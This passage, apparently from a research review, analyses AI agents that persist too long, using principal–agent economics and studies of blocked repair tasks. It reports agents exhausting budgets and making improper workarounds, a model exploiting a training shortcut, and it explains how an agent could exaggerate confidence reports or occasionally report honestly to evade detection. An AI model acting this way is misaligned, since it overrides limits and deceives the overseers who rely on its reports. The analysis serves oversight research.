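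A length penalty fixes this but can easily go too far. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four after 20 steps and four after 80, and each step reduces the reward by 0.001. The rewards are then −0.02 and −0.08. After the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the short failures get a value of +1 and the long ones −1. A penalty a hundred times smaller would produce the same values, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. In a group where two of the eight attempts pass, the same 60 extra steps change the value by only about 0.14. A tiny penalty can therefore teach a model to give up quickly on the tasks it can't yet solve, including some it could have learned to solve with more work.

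Training with a constant reward also does little to teach a model to consider stakes. Passing is always worth 1, so the model gets no extra reward for persisting longer on a task that matters more. The o3 experiment described earlier shows that training can still produce more than a habit, but it didn't measure when the model gave up.

### Repair tasks that an agent can't finish alone

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when they need help to finish a task. They took 102 software repair tasks from ten Python projects and interfered with the environment in twelve ways. Eight model configurations attempted the tasks with a budget of 80 steps each, for 19,371 runs in total.

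Six of the changes created a problem that only outside help could fix, such as a full disk, a source folder the agent couldn't edit or a lost connection to the sandbox. Three others prevented the agent from testing its work but let it edit the code. Two caused faults that cleared after one or two failed attempts. In the remaining condition, the bug the agent was supposed to fix was already gone.

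For the lasting problems, the researchers wrote rules for when the agent had seen enough to know that it needed help. The rule for a protected folder required that the system had refused an edit and that the agent had either seen who owns the folder or failed to change its permissions. The rule for a lost connection required three failed commands in a row, because the temporary version of that fault recovers after two. From the start, the agents could stop honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

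When the agents needed outside help, they had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, usually within about eight steps, but they used up the whole budget in 33.5% of runs. Once they had enough evidence, they made 39 more tool calls on average, and only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps. The budget wasn't too tight, because agents finished 98.5% of runs within it when the environment was intact or the fault was temporary. In about 4% of the runs that needed help, agents also tried improper workarounds, always after they had enough evidence to stop.

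The researchers then repeated the runs with an added tool that ended the run and asked a person for help. They told the agents to use it for lasting infrastructure problems that the agents couldn't fix themselves. In the pairs of runs where the agent had sufficient evidence both times, the share that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents took just as long to find the evidence as before, so the change affected what they did afterward.

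| Model | Solved the task in an intact environment | Hit the limit without the tool | Hit the limit with the tool | Asked for help when it had the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
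| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

In these results, more capable models weren't consistently more persistent. The strongest and weakest models almost never ran out of steps, while two in the middle nearly always did. Models from the same family behaved alike, which suggests that developers' training choices matter more than anything common to all language models. Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards completion, but they didn't train any models to test this.

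Agents that persisted equally long could also do very different things. After losing the connection to the sandbox, Kimi and Haiku each made more than 70 further calls. Of Kimi's calls, 79% exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's. Kimi's repetition looks more like a habit, but retrying the same command is reasonable if the connection might come back. Haiku rarely repeated a command, but this doesn't prove that it had a new idea each time.

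### Ignoring the tool and giving up too soon

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the new tool for requesting help, but it also seldom ran out of steps. It usually stopped by submitting its work as complete but unverified, about 15 calls after the evidence was sufficient. Adding the tool shortened this delay by only one call.

The researchers tried a different kind of support for this model on another 102 tasks. When the model's results matched a known pattern, a monitor sent a message that collected the evidence, such as the refused edit, the folder's owner and the failed attempt to change permissions, and included a partly completed request for help. Requests for help rose from 16.3% of runs to 42.5%. When the researchers repaired the environment after each request, the share of tasks the model eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

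When the agent couldn't edit the source, the monitor sent a message, and the number of runs with a request rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. When the agent lost its connection, the monitor sent no message, and the number went from 62 to 59. This model apparently had the evidence but often failed to combine it into a decision. The partly completed form may also have helped, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

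Making it easier to stop also led to some premature requests for help. In ten runs where the connection failed temporarily, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair, although the connection would have returned after two failed calls. Terra gave up in 9 of the 15 runs where it first met the error while using its editing tool, and in none of the 87 where it first met it on the command line. The fault was equally temporary in both cases, so an agent weighing the chance of recovery should have treated them alike. Terra may have learned to treat a failed edit as a reason to stop. But its earlier actions determined which tool failed first, so the runs could have differed in other ways.

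### When a goal loses value partway through

The blocked tasks changed an agent's chances of success but not the value of a repair. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which the value of continuing does change. A player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each turn offers a different amount of each animal. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while switching to another loses everything already in it. The offers change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so the best move can be to abandon a half-full net.

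The researchers estimated how much more valuable switching had to be than staying before a player was equally likely to do either. An ideal player would score zero, and a positive score means the player persists too long. Scores varied widely among the 2025 models they tested.

| Player | Score | Nets filled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 |
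| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.7 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score because it switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. Centaur, by contrast, abandoned its nets too soon.

GPT-5's persistence was not a habit in the psychologists' sense. It gave up a net when the alternative was good enough and chose the best alternative 94% of the time, so it behaved as if switching carried an additional penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less sensitive to value, as one would expect from a habit, but it may instead have misunderstood the game. In another game in the same study, it kept trying to brew the first potion on the list and succeeded only 7% of the time. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves and kept the rules the same, its success rate rose to 45%.

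### Which explanations the evidence favors

A rigid habit can't explain the results on the blocked tasks, because adding one tool and its instructions cut budget exhaustion by four fifths.

Ignorance of the problem doesn't explain much either, at least in the models that persisted most. When Haiku and Kimi asked for help, they fully identified the obstacle at least 98% of the time, according to a language model that rated their requests. But the form asked them to describe the obstacle, so they may not have recognized it until then. A failure to put the evidence together is a better explanation for Qwen3-Coder 30B, whose behavior changed when the monitor put it together for the model.

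Obedience fits the pattern of changes best. The agents began to stop sooner on infrastructure problems, which the new instructions covered. The instructions didn't cover the case in which the bug was already gone. Gemini 3.1 Pro had hit the limit in 55% of those runs and Kimi in 42%, although both had nearly always seen the supposedly broken code work correctly. Across all eight models, the tool didn't reduce the number of runs that hit the limit in this condition. These runs resemble a devaluation test, since the agents had nothing left to gain from a repair, but the prompt still included a request to fix the bug. An agent could have kept working because it trusted the prompt more than its own check.

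Obedience is only part of the explanation, because agents given the same instructions asked for help in only 2 of 264 runs when a software package was missing. They may have thought they could write a substitute, and so not seen the missing package as a problem they couldn't fix themselves.

A strategic bias also remains possible. If an agent values a repaired program and loses nothing by taking more steps, it should use the whole budget as long as it sees any chance of success. The new tool might then have worked by offering it another ending that it valued. Outside these tasks, some models persisted longer when they liked the recipient of a payment, and o4-mini was willing to fund a failing division when its assigned character stood to gain. These results give some support to strategic bias, but neither shows how a model would respond if only the value of success changed.

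The evidence favors a learned default of trying to finish the task, which the right instructions can override in most of these models. We can't yet call this default a habit, because Chen and colleagues kept the stakes the same throughout. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) raises a similar open question, whether agents break rules more often when finishing the task is worth more, and notes that existing studies don't isolate the mechanisms involved.

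### An experiment that varies stakes and evidence together

The lost connection could provide the missing test. Suppose each retry has a 20% chance of restoring the connection if the outage is temporary and no chance if it is lasting. A status page tells the agent how likely the outage is to be temporary. Each retry costs 1 unit of the company's money, and a completed repair is worth either 20 or 40 units. This problem has the same form as the company's decision about monthly tests, so the table shows how many failed retries an agent should allow before stopping.

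| Chance that the outage is temporary | Repair worth 20 | Repair worth 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 80% | 12 | 15 |

An agent with a strategic bias would retry more often than recommended in the table, but its retries would still rise with both the value and the chance of success. For example, an agent that valued every repair twice as much as the company does would follow the right-hand column when the repair was worth 20. An agent with a habit would retry about the same number of times in every cell. An obedient agent would do the same if told to "keep trying until it works", but not if the researchers changed the instruction to "stop when another attempt isn't worth the cost".

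To detect mistaken beliefs without disturbing the original run, the researchers could copy the run after every failed retry and ask the copy for the chance that the outage is temporary. From a starting chance of 50%, the correct answer after five failures is just under 25%. If the copy answers 60%, the agent is too optimistic, regardless of how much it values a repair.

The row for a lasting outage shows why the experiment has to vary both the stakes and the evidence. A model might try harder whenever the prompt describes a task as important. If the experiment varied only the stakes, this would look like a response to incentives. But if the model also retried more for a valuable repair when the status page ruled out recovery, it would be treating importance as a cue to persist, whether or not persisting could help.

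Stating the values in the prompt has the same problem as the games with written payoffs, because a model could do the arithmetic without caring about the result. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish between changing a model by description and changing it through the consequences of its own actions. A model that reads a description may just respond as its training text suggests a person would. They found that none of 43 studies applying psychiatric terms to machines had ruled this out.

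Researchers could avoid descriptions by adapting the rat experiment to an open-weight model. They would train the model to repair programs for blue credits and answer questions for green credits, and let it exchange both for reward. Then, in separate episodes without repairs or questions, they would stop rewarding one copy of the model for blue credits and another copy for green credits. They would check that each copy now preferred the credits that still had value, as Adams and Dickinson checked that both groups of rats disliked their foods equally. Finally, both copies would attempt blocked repair tasks without earning anything.

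The model's persistence would be at least partly goal-directed if the copy whose repair credits had lost their value gave up sooner, and a habit if both copies persisted equally. Because the copies are identical until the credits change, any reliable difference between them must come from that change. Schulz and Scheuber recommend this comparison, which no experiment on animals can match. Repeating the test after different amounts of training would show whether longer training makes a model's persistence less sensitive to value, as it did in some of the rats.

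## What happens to incentive results when the bias is a habit

If researchers ran that experiment and found that a model's persistence was a habit, the battery company would still want to stop its agent in time and use what the agent knows. How much of Guo's advice the company could keep would depend partly on whether it could still find out what the agent believes.

We can compare three agents, all of which work longer than the company wants if left alone. The strategic agent, taken from Guo's model, has an η of 2, compared with the company's 0.5, and does whatever serves it best. The silent agent keeps testing until something outside it ends the work, so its behavior reveals nothing about what it believes. The candid agent truthfully reports how likely it thinks the additives are to be good, even when the company will use the answer to stop it early.

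### An example with two starting probabilities

As before, good additives yield one success a month on average, and the discount rate is 0.1 a month. After reading the literature, the agent puts the chance that the additives are good at either 30% or 70%. The company knows only that these two estimates are equally likely.

By the stopping formula given earlier, the company would ideally stop after ln(5.5 × odds) months without a success. The odds are 3/7 at 30% and 7/3 at 70%, so it would stop at 0.86 and 2.55 months. The strategic agent wants to stop 1.39 months later in each case, at 2.24 and 3.94 months.

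Suppose the company offers a choice between its two ideal stops. A strategic agent that starts at 30% compares its gains over the safe task, as a fraction of that task's value:

0.86 months: 0.6 × 0.6106 − 0.7 × 0.0822 = 0.309

2.55 months: 0.6 × 0.9396 − 0.7 × 0.2252 = 0.406

This agent and one that starts at 70% both take 2.55 months, so the company learns nothing, and it gains 0.122 on average. A single deadline of 1.70 months, the company's ideal stopping time at a probability of 50%, would bring it 0.133.

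The company can do even better by making the long option long enough to put off the agent at 30%. If the choice is between 1.44 and 3.42 months, that agent gets 0.383 from either, so it is willing to take the shorter option, while the agent at 70% prefers the longer one. The company then gains 0.140, the most it can get from two enforced stopping times. Guo's proof that a simple deadline is best doesn't apply here because it assumes a continuous range of starting probabilities.

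*Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives a rule with a similar gap. Its principal doesn't know how common each situation is, so it chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. That rule randomly draws the set of actions the agent may take and uses a gap to control when the agent may abandon a default. But the gap can only influence an agent that compares the options on either side of it.

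The table shows the company's average gain under each rule, assuming that the silent agent always works until the last date allowed.

| Rule | Strategic agent | Silent agent | Candid agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One deadline at 1.70 months | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| A choice of 1.44 or 3.42 months | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.140 |
| 0.86 or 2.55 months, depending on what the agent reports | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.148 |

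With the candid agent, the company can impose its ideal stop in both cases. It gains 0.034 when the agent starts at 30% and 0.261 when it starts at 70%, an average of 0.148. That is about 5% more than it can get from the strategic agent. The most it can get from the silent agent is about 5% less than from the strategic agent, so a habit can either help or hurt the company.

The candid agent's advantage depends on its accuracy as well as its honesty. If it sincerely reports the wrong one of the two probabilities 15% of the time, the company should stop after 1.13 or 2.28 months, and the company's gain falls to 0.140, which is no more than it gets with the strategic agent.

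### The deadline, and what happens before it

The earlier example, in which θ was equally likely to be anything from 10% to 90%, fits Guo's assumptions better. For the strategic agent, the best deadline is 2.02 months and the company's average gain is 0.137. For the silent agent, the best deadline is 1.70 months and the gain is 0.133. The silent agent's deadline is shorter because silent agents never leave early, so the average starting θ of those still working stays at 50%. The most pessimistic strategic agents leave before the deadline, which raises that average to 57.7%.

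If the company gives a silent agent the deadline meant for a strategic one, or the reverse, it loses only about 1% of its gain here. But with no deadline, a silent agent would test bad additives forever, and the company would end up 25% worse off than if it had stayed with the safe task.

Letting a strategic agent stop before the deadline is useful because pessimistic strategic agents do stop early. A silent agent never uses this freedom, so granting it is harmless but has no value. With a candid agent, the company should make the stopping decision itself. If the company asks the agent for θ and imposes its own ideal stop each time, it gains 0.155.

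The company can also learn θ from the candid agent without knowing the agent's η, which it needed to work out θ from the strategic agent's stopping time. A late stop by the silent agent is not evidence of optimism, and a company that treated it as evidence would fund bad projects for too long.

Guo's rule is time consistent for the strategic agent because each early stop reveals θ too late for the company to use. With the silent agent, the company is willing to keep to its deadline because it learns only from the test results, and its estimate reaches its own threshold at exactly 1.70 months. With the candid agent, the company imposes the stop that it wants anyway.

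The choice between 1.44 and 3.42 months, however, gets the company 0.140 from the strategic agent only if the company can commit to the later date. An agent that continues past 1.44 months reveals that it started at 70%, and the company would then rather stop at 2.55 months than wait until 3.42. If an agent that started at 30% expects this, it continues too, because stopping at 2.55 months is worth 0.406 to it and stopping at 1.44 is worth 0.383.

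| Part of the rule | Strategic agent | Silent agent | Candid agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best deadline | 2.02 months | 1.70 months | A different one for each report, up to 3.90 months |
| Freedom before the deadline | Useful | Unused | Harmful |
| What the company learns from the agent | θ, if the agent stops early and the company knows its η | Nothing | θ, from its report |
| Does the company want to keep to the rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

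Even with strategic agents, whether a deadline helps can depend on commitment. *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) models a decision maker who evaluates an agent as evidence arrives and weaker agents drop out. In this model, imposing a deadline without the power to commit to it makes the decision maker worse off. A silent agent doesn't respond to what it expects the company to do, so the company need only consider its own reasons for changing the deadline.

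### Paying for results

Guo's basic model rules out payments. Halac and colleagues allow them, but their agent has the opposite bias to Guo's. It is inclined to do too little work, because it doesn't care whether the project succeeds and each period of work takes effort that the principal can't see.

We can apply their model to this reference's first example, in which a breakthrough was worth $5 million, a month of testing cost $250,000 and a good additive had a 20% chance of success each month. Suppose a contractor pays the monthly cost and the company can't see whether it does the work. The company can sell the contractor the project for about $636,000, the expected profit before discounting, and promise to pay it the full $5 million for a breakthrough. The contractor then bears all the costs and gets all the gains, so it chooses to stop after five failed months, as the company would.

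If the contractor also has private knowledge of its ability, the company offers two contracts. The more able contractor works for the efficient length of time. The less able one usually stops too early, because the company shortens the less able contractor's contract to make it less tempting to the more able one.

The less able contractor's bonus for a success also rises over time. If the company wants it to work for five months, its bonus in the fifth has to be at least

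250,000 / (0.2906 × 0.2) = about $4.30 million

where 0.2906 is the chance that the additives are good after four failures. A first-month bonus of $2.5 million would cover the cost of that month's work. But the contractor could then do nothing in the first month and try for the larger bonuses later. At a discount factor of 0.99 a month, the first bonus therefore has to be about $4.25 million.

The contract works because the contractor compares the bonus with the effort of working at every step. If an agent doesn't respond to bonuses, no schedule of them can change when it works or stops.

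Paying for success also wouldn't help with an agent that wants to continue for too long, because the payment would raise its η. The company would have to pay the agent to stop. In the example with two starting probabilities, suppose the safe task is worth the same to both players and the company offers the choice of 1.44 or 3.42 months. Each dollar the company paid the pessimistic agent to accept an earlier stop would improve the company's own result by only about 36 cents, so it wouldn't pay even an agent that responds to money.

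Prompt experiments suggest that many models don't respond to a promised bonus. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. The models answered 68.6% correctly when the prompt offered $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tips and threats had no meaningful effect on scores on difficult academic benchmarks, though the wording sometimes changed results on individual questions a lot and unpredictably.

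Belotti and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models have no effort to adjust and always work as hard as their architecture allows, since a direct request for effort improved models' writing in the sponsor experiment described earlier. Their tasks also left little room for extra effort to help. Four of the eight were nearly solved already, and the hardest ones tested abilities, such as exact counting, that trying harder may not improve. With 3,680 answers under each prompt, their experiment could easily have missed an effect of one or two percentage points. Some of the reported p-values are also greater than 1, which is impossible, so the raw percentages are safer to rely on.

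Payment could still influence the provider, even if it had no effect on the model. If the provider bought the project and paid for every wasted month, it would itself have a reason to limit the model's work.

### Agents that don't fully optimize

Economists have studied several kinds of agents that do not fully optimize. One is the commitment type, a player that follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, considered an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor costs the firm more than sharing the market, but competitors think there is a small chance that it would always fight. Even a firm that would rather share may then fight the early competitors to deter later ones.

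*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that a firm can build a reputation for fighting even if competitors initially see only a small chance that it always fights. Suppose they put that chance at 1%, and stay away whenever they think a fight is at least 50% likely. Each time they enter and the firm fights, that probability at least doubles, so this can happen at most six times. A sufficiently patient firm can therefore do almost as well as one that could publicly commit to fighting.

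The silent agent fits the idea of a commitment type, and so does the candid agent, because it always tells the truth. In reputation models, however, a strategic agent may imitate the candid one. Suppose a strategic agent admits on a small project that it starts at 30%, and the company then trusts its reports on a project ten times as large. Without the admission, the company would have imposed the 1.70-month deadline on the large project. The admission lowers the agent's payoff by 0.097 now, while being believed later raises it by 0.59 on average, in the same units. The agent therefore benefits from honesty if it gives the later project a weight of more than about 17%. An agent that cares only about its current session has no reason to build this reputation.

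Agents can also depart from optimization by learning from past payoffs. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that mostly repeat whichever action has earned the most in total so far. In its example, the agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a high effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. A success is worth 1 to the principal. If the principal always pays the agent the same share of that value, the principal can earn at most 1/3 per round.

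The principal can earn more by paying the agent slightly more than two thirds of each success for half the rounds and then nothing. During the paid half, moderate and high effort would each have earned the agent about 1/6 per round. During the unpaid half, the cumulative earnings from high effort fall by 1/2 per round, while those from moderate effort fall by only 1/6. The agent therefore switches to moderate effort and works unpaid until the end, when the cumulative earnings from moderate effort reach zero. The principal averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

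This trick is much less profitable if the principal isn't sure when the relationship will end. It also fails against a more careful learner that checks, for each action it took, whether another would have done better in the same rounds.

A deployed language model with fixed weights and no memory doesn't learn this way. But a model might if it keeps records of which choices earned more, or if its developer keeps training it on its deployed work. At first, such an agent could look as if it had a habit. Suppose working longer earned it 0.1 more per project than stopping early, on average, over 100 projects. The company then introduces a charge, so that working longer earns 0.3 less than stopping early. If the agent goes by total past earnings, it will need 34 more projects before stopping early looks better. A company that tested the charge on ten projects would wrongly conclude that the agent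 ignored incentives.

An agent can also optimize perfectly but misunderstand the world. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), the principal has an accurate model of how actions lead to outcomes and the agent has a wrong one. The principal looks for the cheapest contract that makes the desired action best according to the agent's model. In 20 small random problems, the principal promised more than it would have promised an agent with accurate beliefs, but paid less and did better overall. For example, an agent might think an event has a 30% chance when the true chance is 5%. A promise of $1 million if the event happens is then worth $300,000 to the agent but costs the principal only $50,000 on average.

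This fits a language model that continues because it overestimates its chances. The company may prefer to correct the mistake, since an agent with the wrong model will also choose the wrong tests. Yılmaz and colleagues also have the principal infer the agent's model from its choices. The principal starts with a list of candidate models and updates the probability of each one after seeing what the agent chooses. This method assumes that the agent always does what is best according to its model. If the company used the method on the silent agent, it would probably mistake the habit for extreme optimism and then try to correct a belief that wasn't causing the problem.

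### Predicting with payoffs the agent may not have

A defender of the standard model could reply that it can predict an agent's behavior even if the agent has no real payoffs. Milton Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming the player knows the physics, even though the player doesn't calculate anything.

This defense is partly convincing. Suppose an agent has learned to quit whenever its estimate falls below 4.3%, without weighing payoffs. It will stop exactly when a strategic agent with an η of 2 would, from any starting probability. Pessimistic agents with this habit also quit early, so Guo's deadline of 2.02 months is still the best one, and giving the agent freedom before then is still useful. In the game with stated payoffs described earlier, several models also switched close to the point that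 economic theory predicts.

Problems arise when the company uses the fitted payoffs to choose a new rule. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, warned that relationships estimated under one government policy can break down under another, because people change their behavior in response. Economists often deal with this by estimating preferences, which they hope will stay the same when the policy changes.

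If the bias is a fixed habit, the agent won't respond to any change in the value of a success. The fitted payoffs predict that it will, so the company would make better predictions by assuming that the agent's behavior would stay the same.

Other learned rules depend on a feature of the environment that the company never thought to include. Suppose an agent always uses up its budget and has only had budgets of 3.09 months. It looks exactly like a strategic agent with an η of 2. If the company raises the budget to six months, the strategic agent will still stop after 3.09 months without a success, while the agent that always uses up its budget will use all six.

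Another experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* shows how badly such a rule can fail. The models could again pay to uncover the hazard in a partner's task, and between rounds they used their scores to rewrite their own instructions. During training, however, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value. Muse Spark 1.1 learned to rely on this pattern instead of paying for the information. Its team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

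The researcher then kept these instructions fixed and changed how an option's visible value related to its safety. When visible value no longer indicated which option was unsafe, team success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-value option was always unsafe, team success fell to zero. Anyone who looked only at the perfect training scores would have thought the model was good at protecting its partner.

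The fitted payoffs are therefore most useful for forecasting behavior under rules close to those the company has already tried. Before relying on them for a new contract, the company should try that contract on a few projects and see whether the agent changes its behavior as predicted.

### Choosing a way to stop the agent

If the agent doesn't respond to payment, the company can still give it instructions, make stopping easier, impose an outside limit or ask the developer to retrain it.

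The company can give the agent its own threshold as an instruction, for example "stop when you think the chance that the additives are good is below 15.4%". An agent that follows the instruction and judges its chances accurately will stop at the company's ideal time from any starting probability. The company doesn't need to know the agent's η or ask for its estimate. But a strategic agent could ignore the instruction or claim its estimate was still above the threshold, and a silent agent would keep working.

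If an agent continues only because it has no acceptable way to end the task, making it easier to stop helps. In the blocked repair tasks, a tool to ask for help greatly reduced the number of runs that used the whole budget, though it also led to some premature requests. The tool would have less effect on a strategic agent that preferred to continue.

An outside limit doesn't require the agent's cooperation, as long as the scaffold enforces it and the agent can't change it. But the limit doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so in the example with two starting probabilities, the company loses about 10% of what it could have gained. That loss may be acceptable if the company isn't sure what kind of agent it has.

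The company can combine these measures by asking for the agent's estimate, setting a limit based on the answer and enforcing that limit from outside. The company then relies on the agent's honesty but not on its willingness to stop. This works best for an honest agent that can't follow its own plan to stop.

Retraining could remove the habit, but it could also make the agent dishonest. Suppose the developer rewards the agent for each project that succeeds, and the company sets time limits based on the agent's reports. If the agent starts with 30% confidence in a project and reports that figure, it gets 0.86 months and has a 17% chance of success. If it claims 70%, it gets 2.55 months and a 28% chance. Reinforcement learning would therefore favor exaggeration, even if the agent initially had no wish to deceive.

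The developer could instead reward accurate reports on simulated projects where it knows whether the additives are good. One way is to subtract the square of the difference between the reported probability and the truth, counting good additives as 1 and bad ones as 0. If an agent believes the chance is 30%, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.37 if it reports 70%. But the developer would have to keep project success out of the reward for reporting, or a longer project could still make exaggeration worthwhile.

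### Mixed and changing agents

Suppose the company in the example with two starting probabilities doesn't know whether its agent is candid or strategic, and either is equally likely. A strategic agent would claim 70%, so the company can trust a report of 30% and should stop after 0.86 months. But a report of 70% could come from a pessimistic strategic agent, so the company should treat it as a probability of about 57% and stop after 1.97 months. Its average gain is 0.139, more than it would get by ignoring the reports.

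If the company can commit to later dates, offering the choice between 1.44 and 3.42 months is slightly better, because it yields 0.140 from both agents. Relying on reports becomes better once the chance that the agent is candid exceeds about 60%. Offering the choice is much riskier if the agent might be silent, because a silent agent will work for all 3.42 months, which reduces the gain to 0.099.

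The same model can also behave differently depending on the problem. In the blocked repair tasks, models that asked for help when the disk was full almost never asked when a software package was missing. The company could therefore rely on the agent's reports about one kind of problem and use a fixed limit for another.

It would be more serious if a candid agent became strategic, perhaps because an update taught it that optimistic reports lead to longer projects. If the company kept following the agent's reports, its gain would fall from 0.148 to 0.122, below the 0.133 it could get by ignoring them. The rule that makes the best use of an honest habit is therefore also the one an agent can exploit once it starts responding to incentives.

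The company might notice the change from the agent's reports. A candid agent should report 30% on about half of its projects, while a strategic agent would always report 70%. A candid agent would report 70% five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so after such a run the company could go back to the 1.70-month deadline while it retested the agent. It would have to check the reports after every update. An agent that wanted to keep the company's trust could still avoid detection by occasionally reporting 30% on projects it didn't care about.
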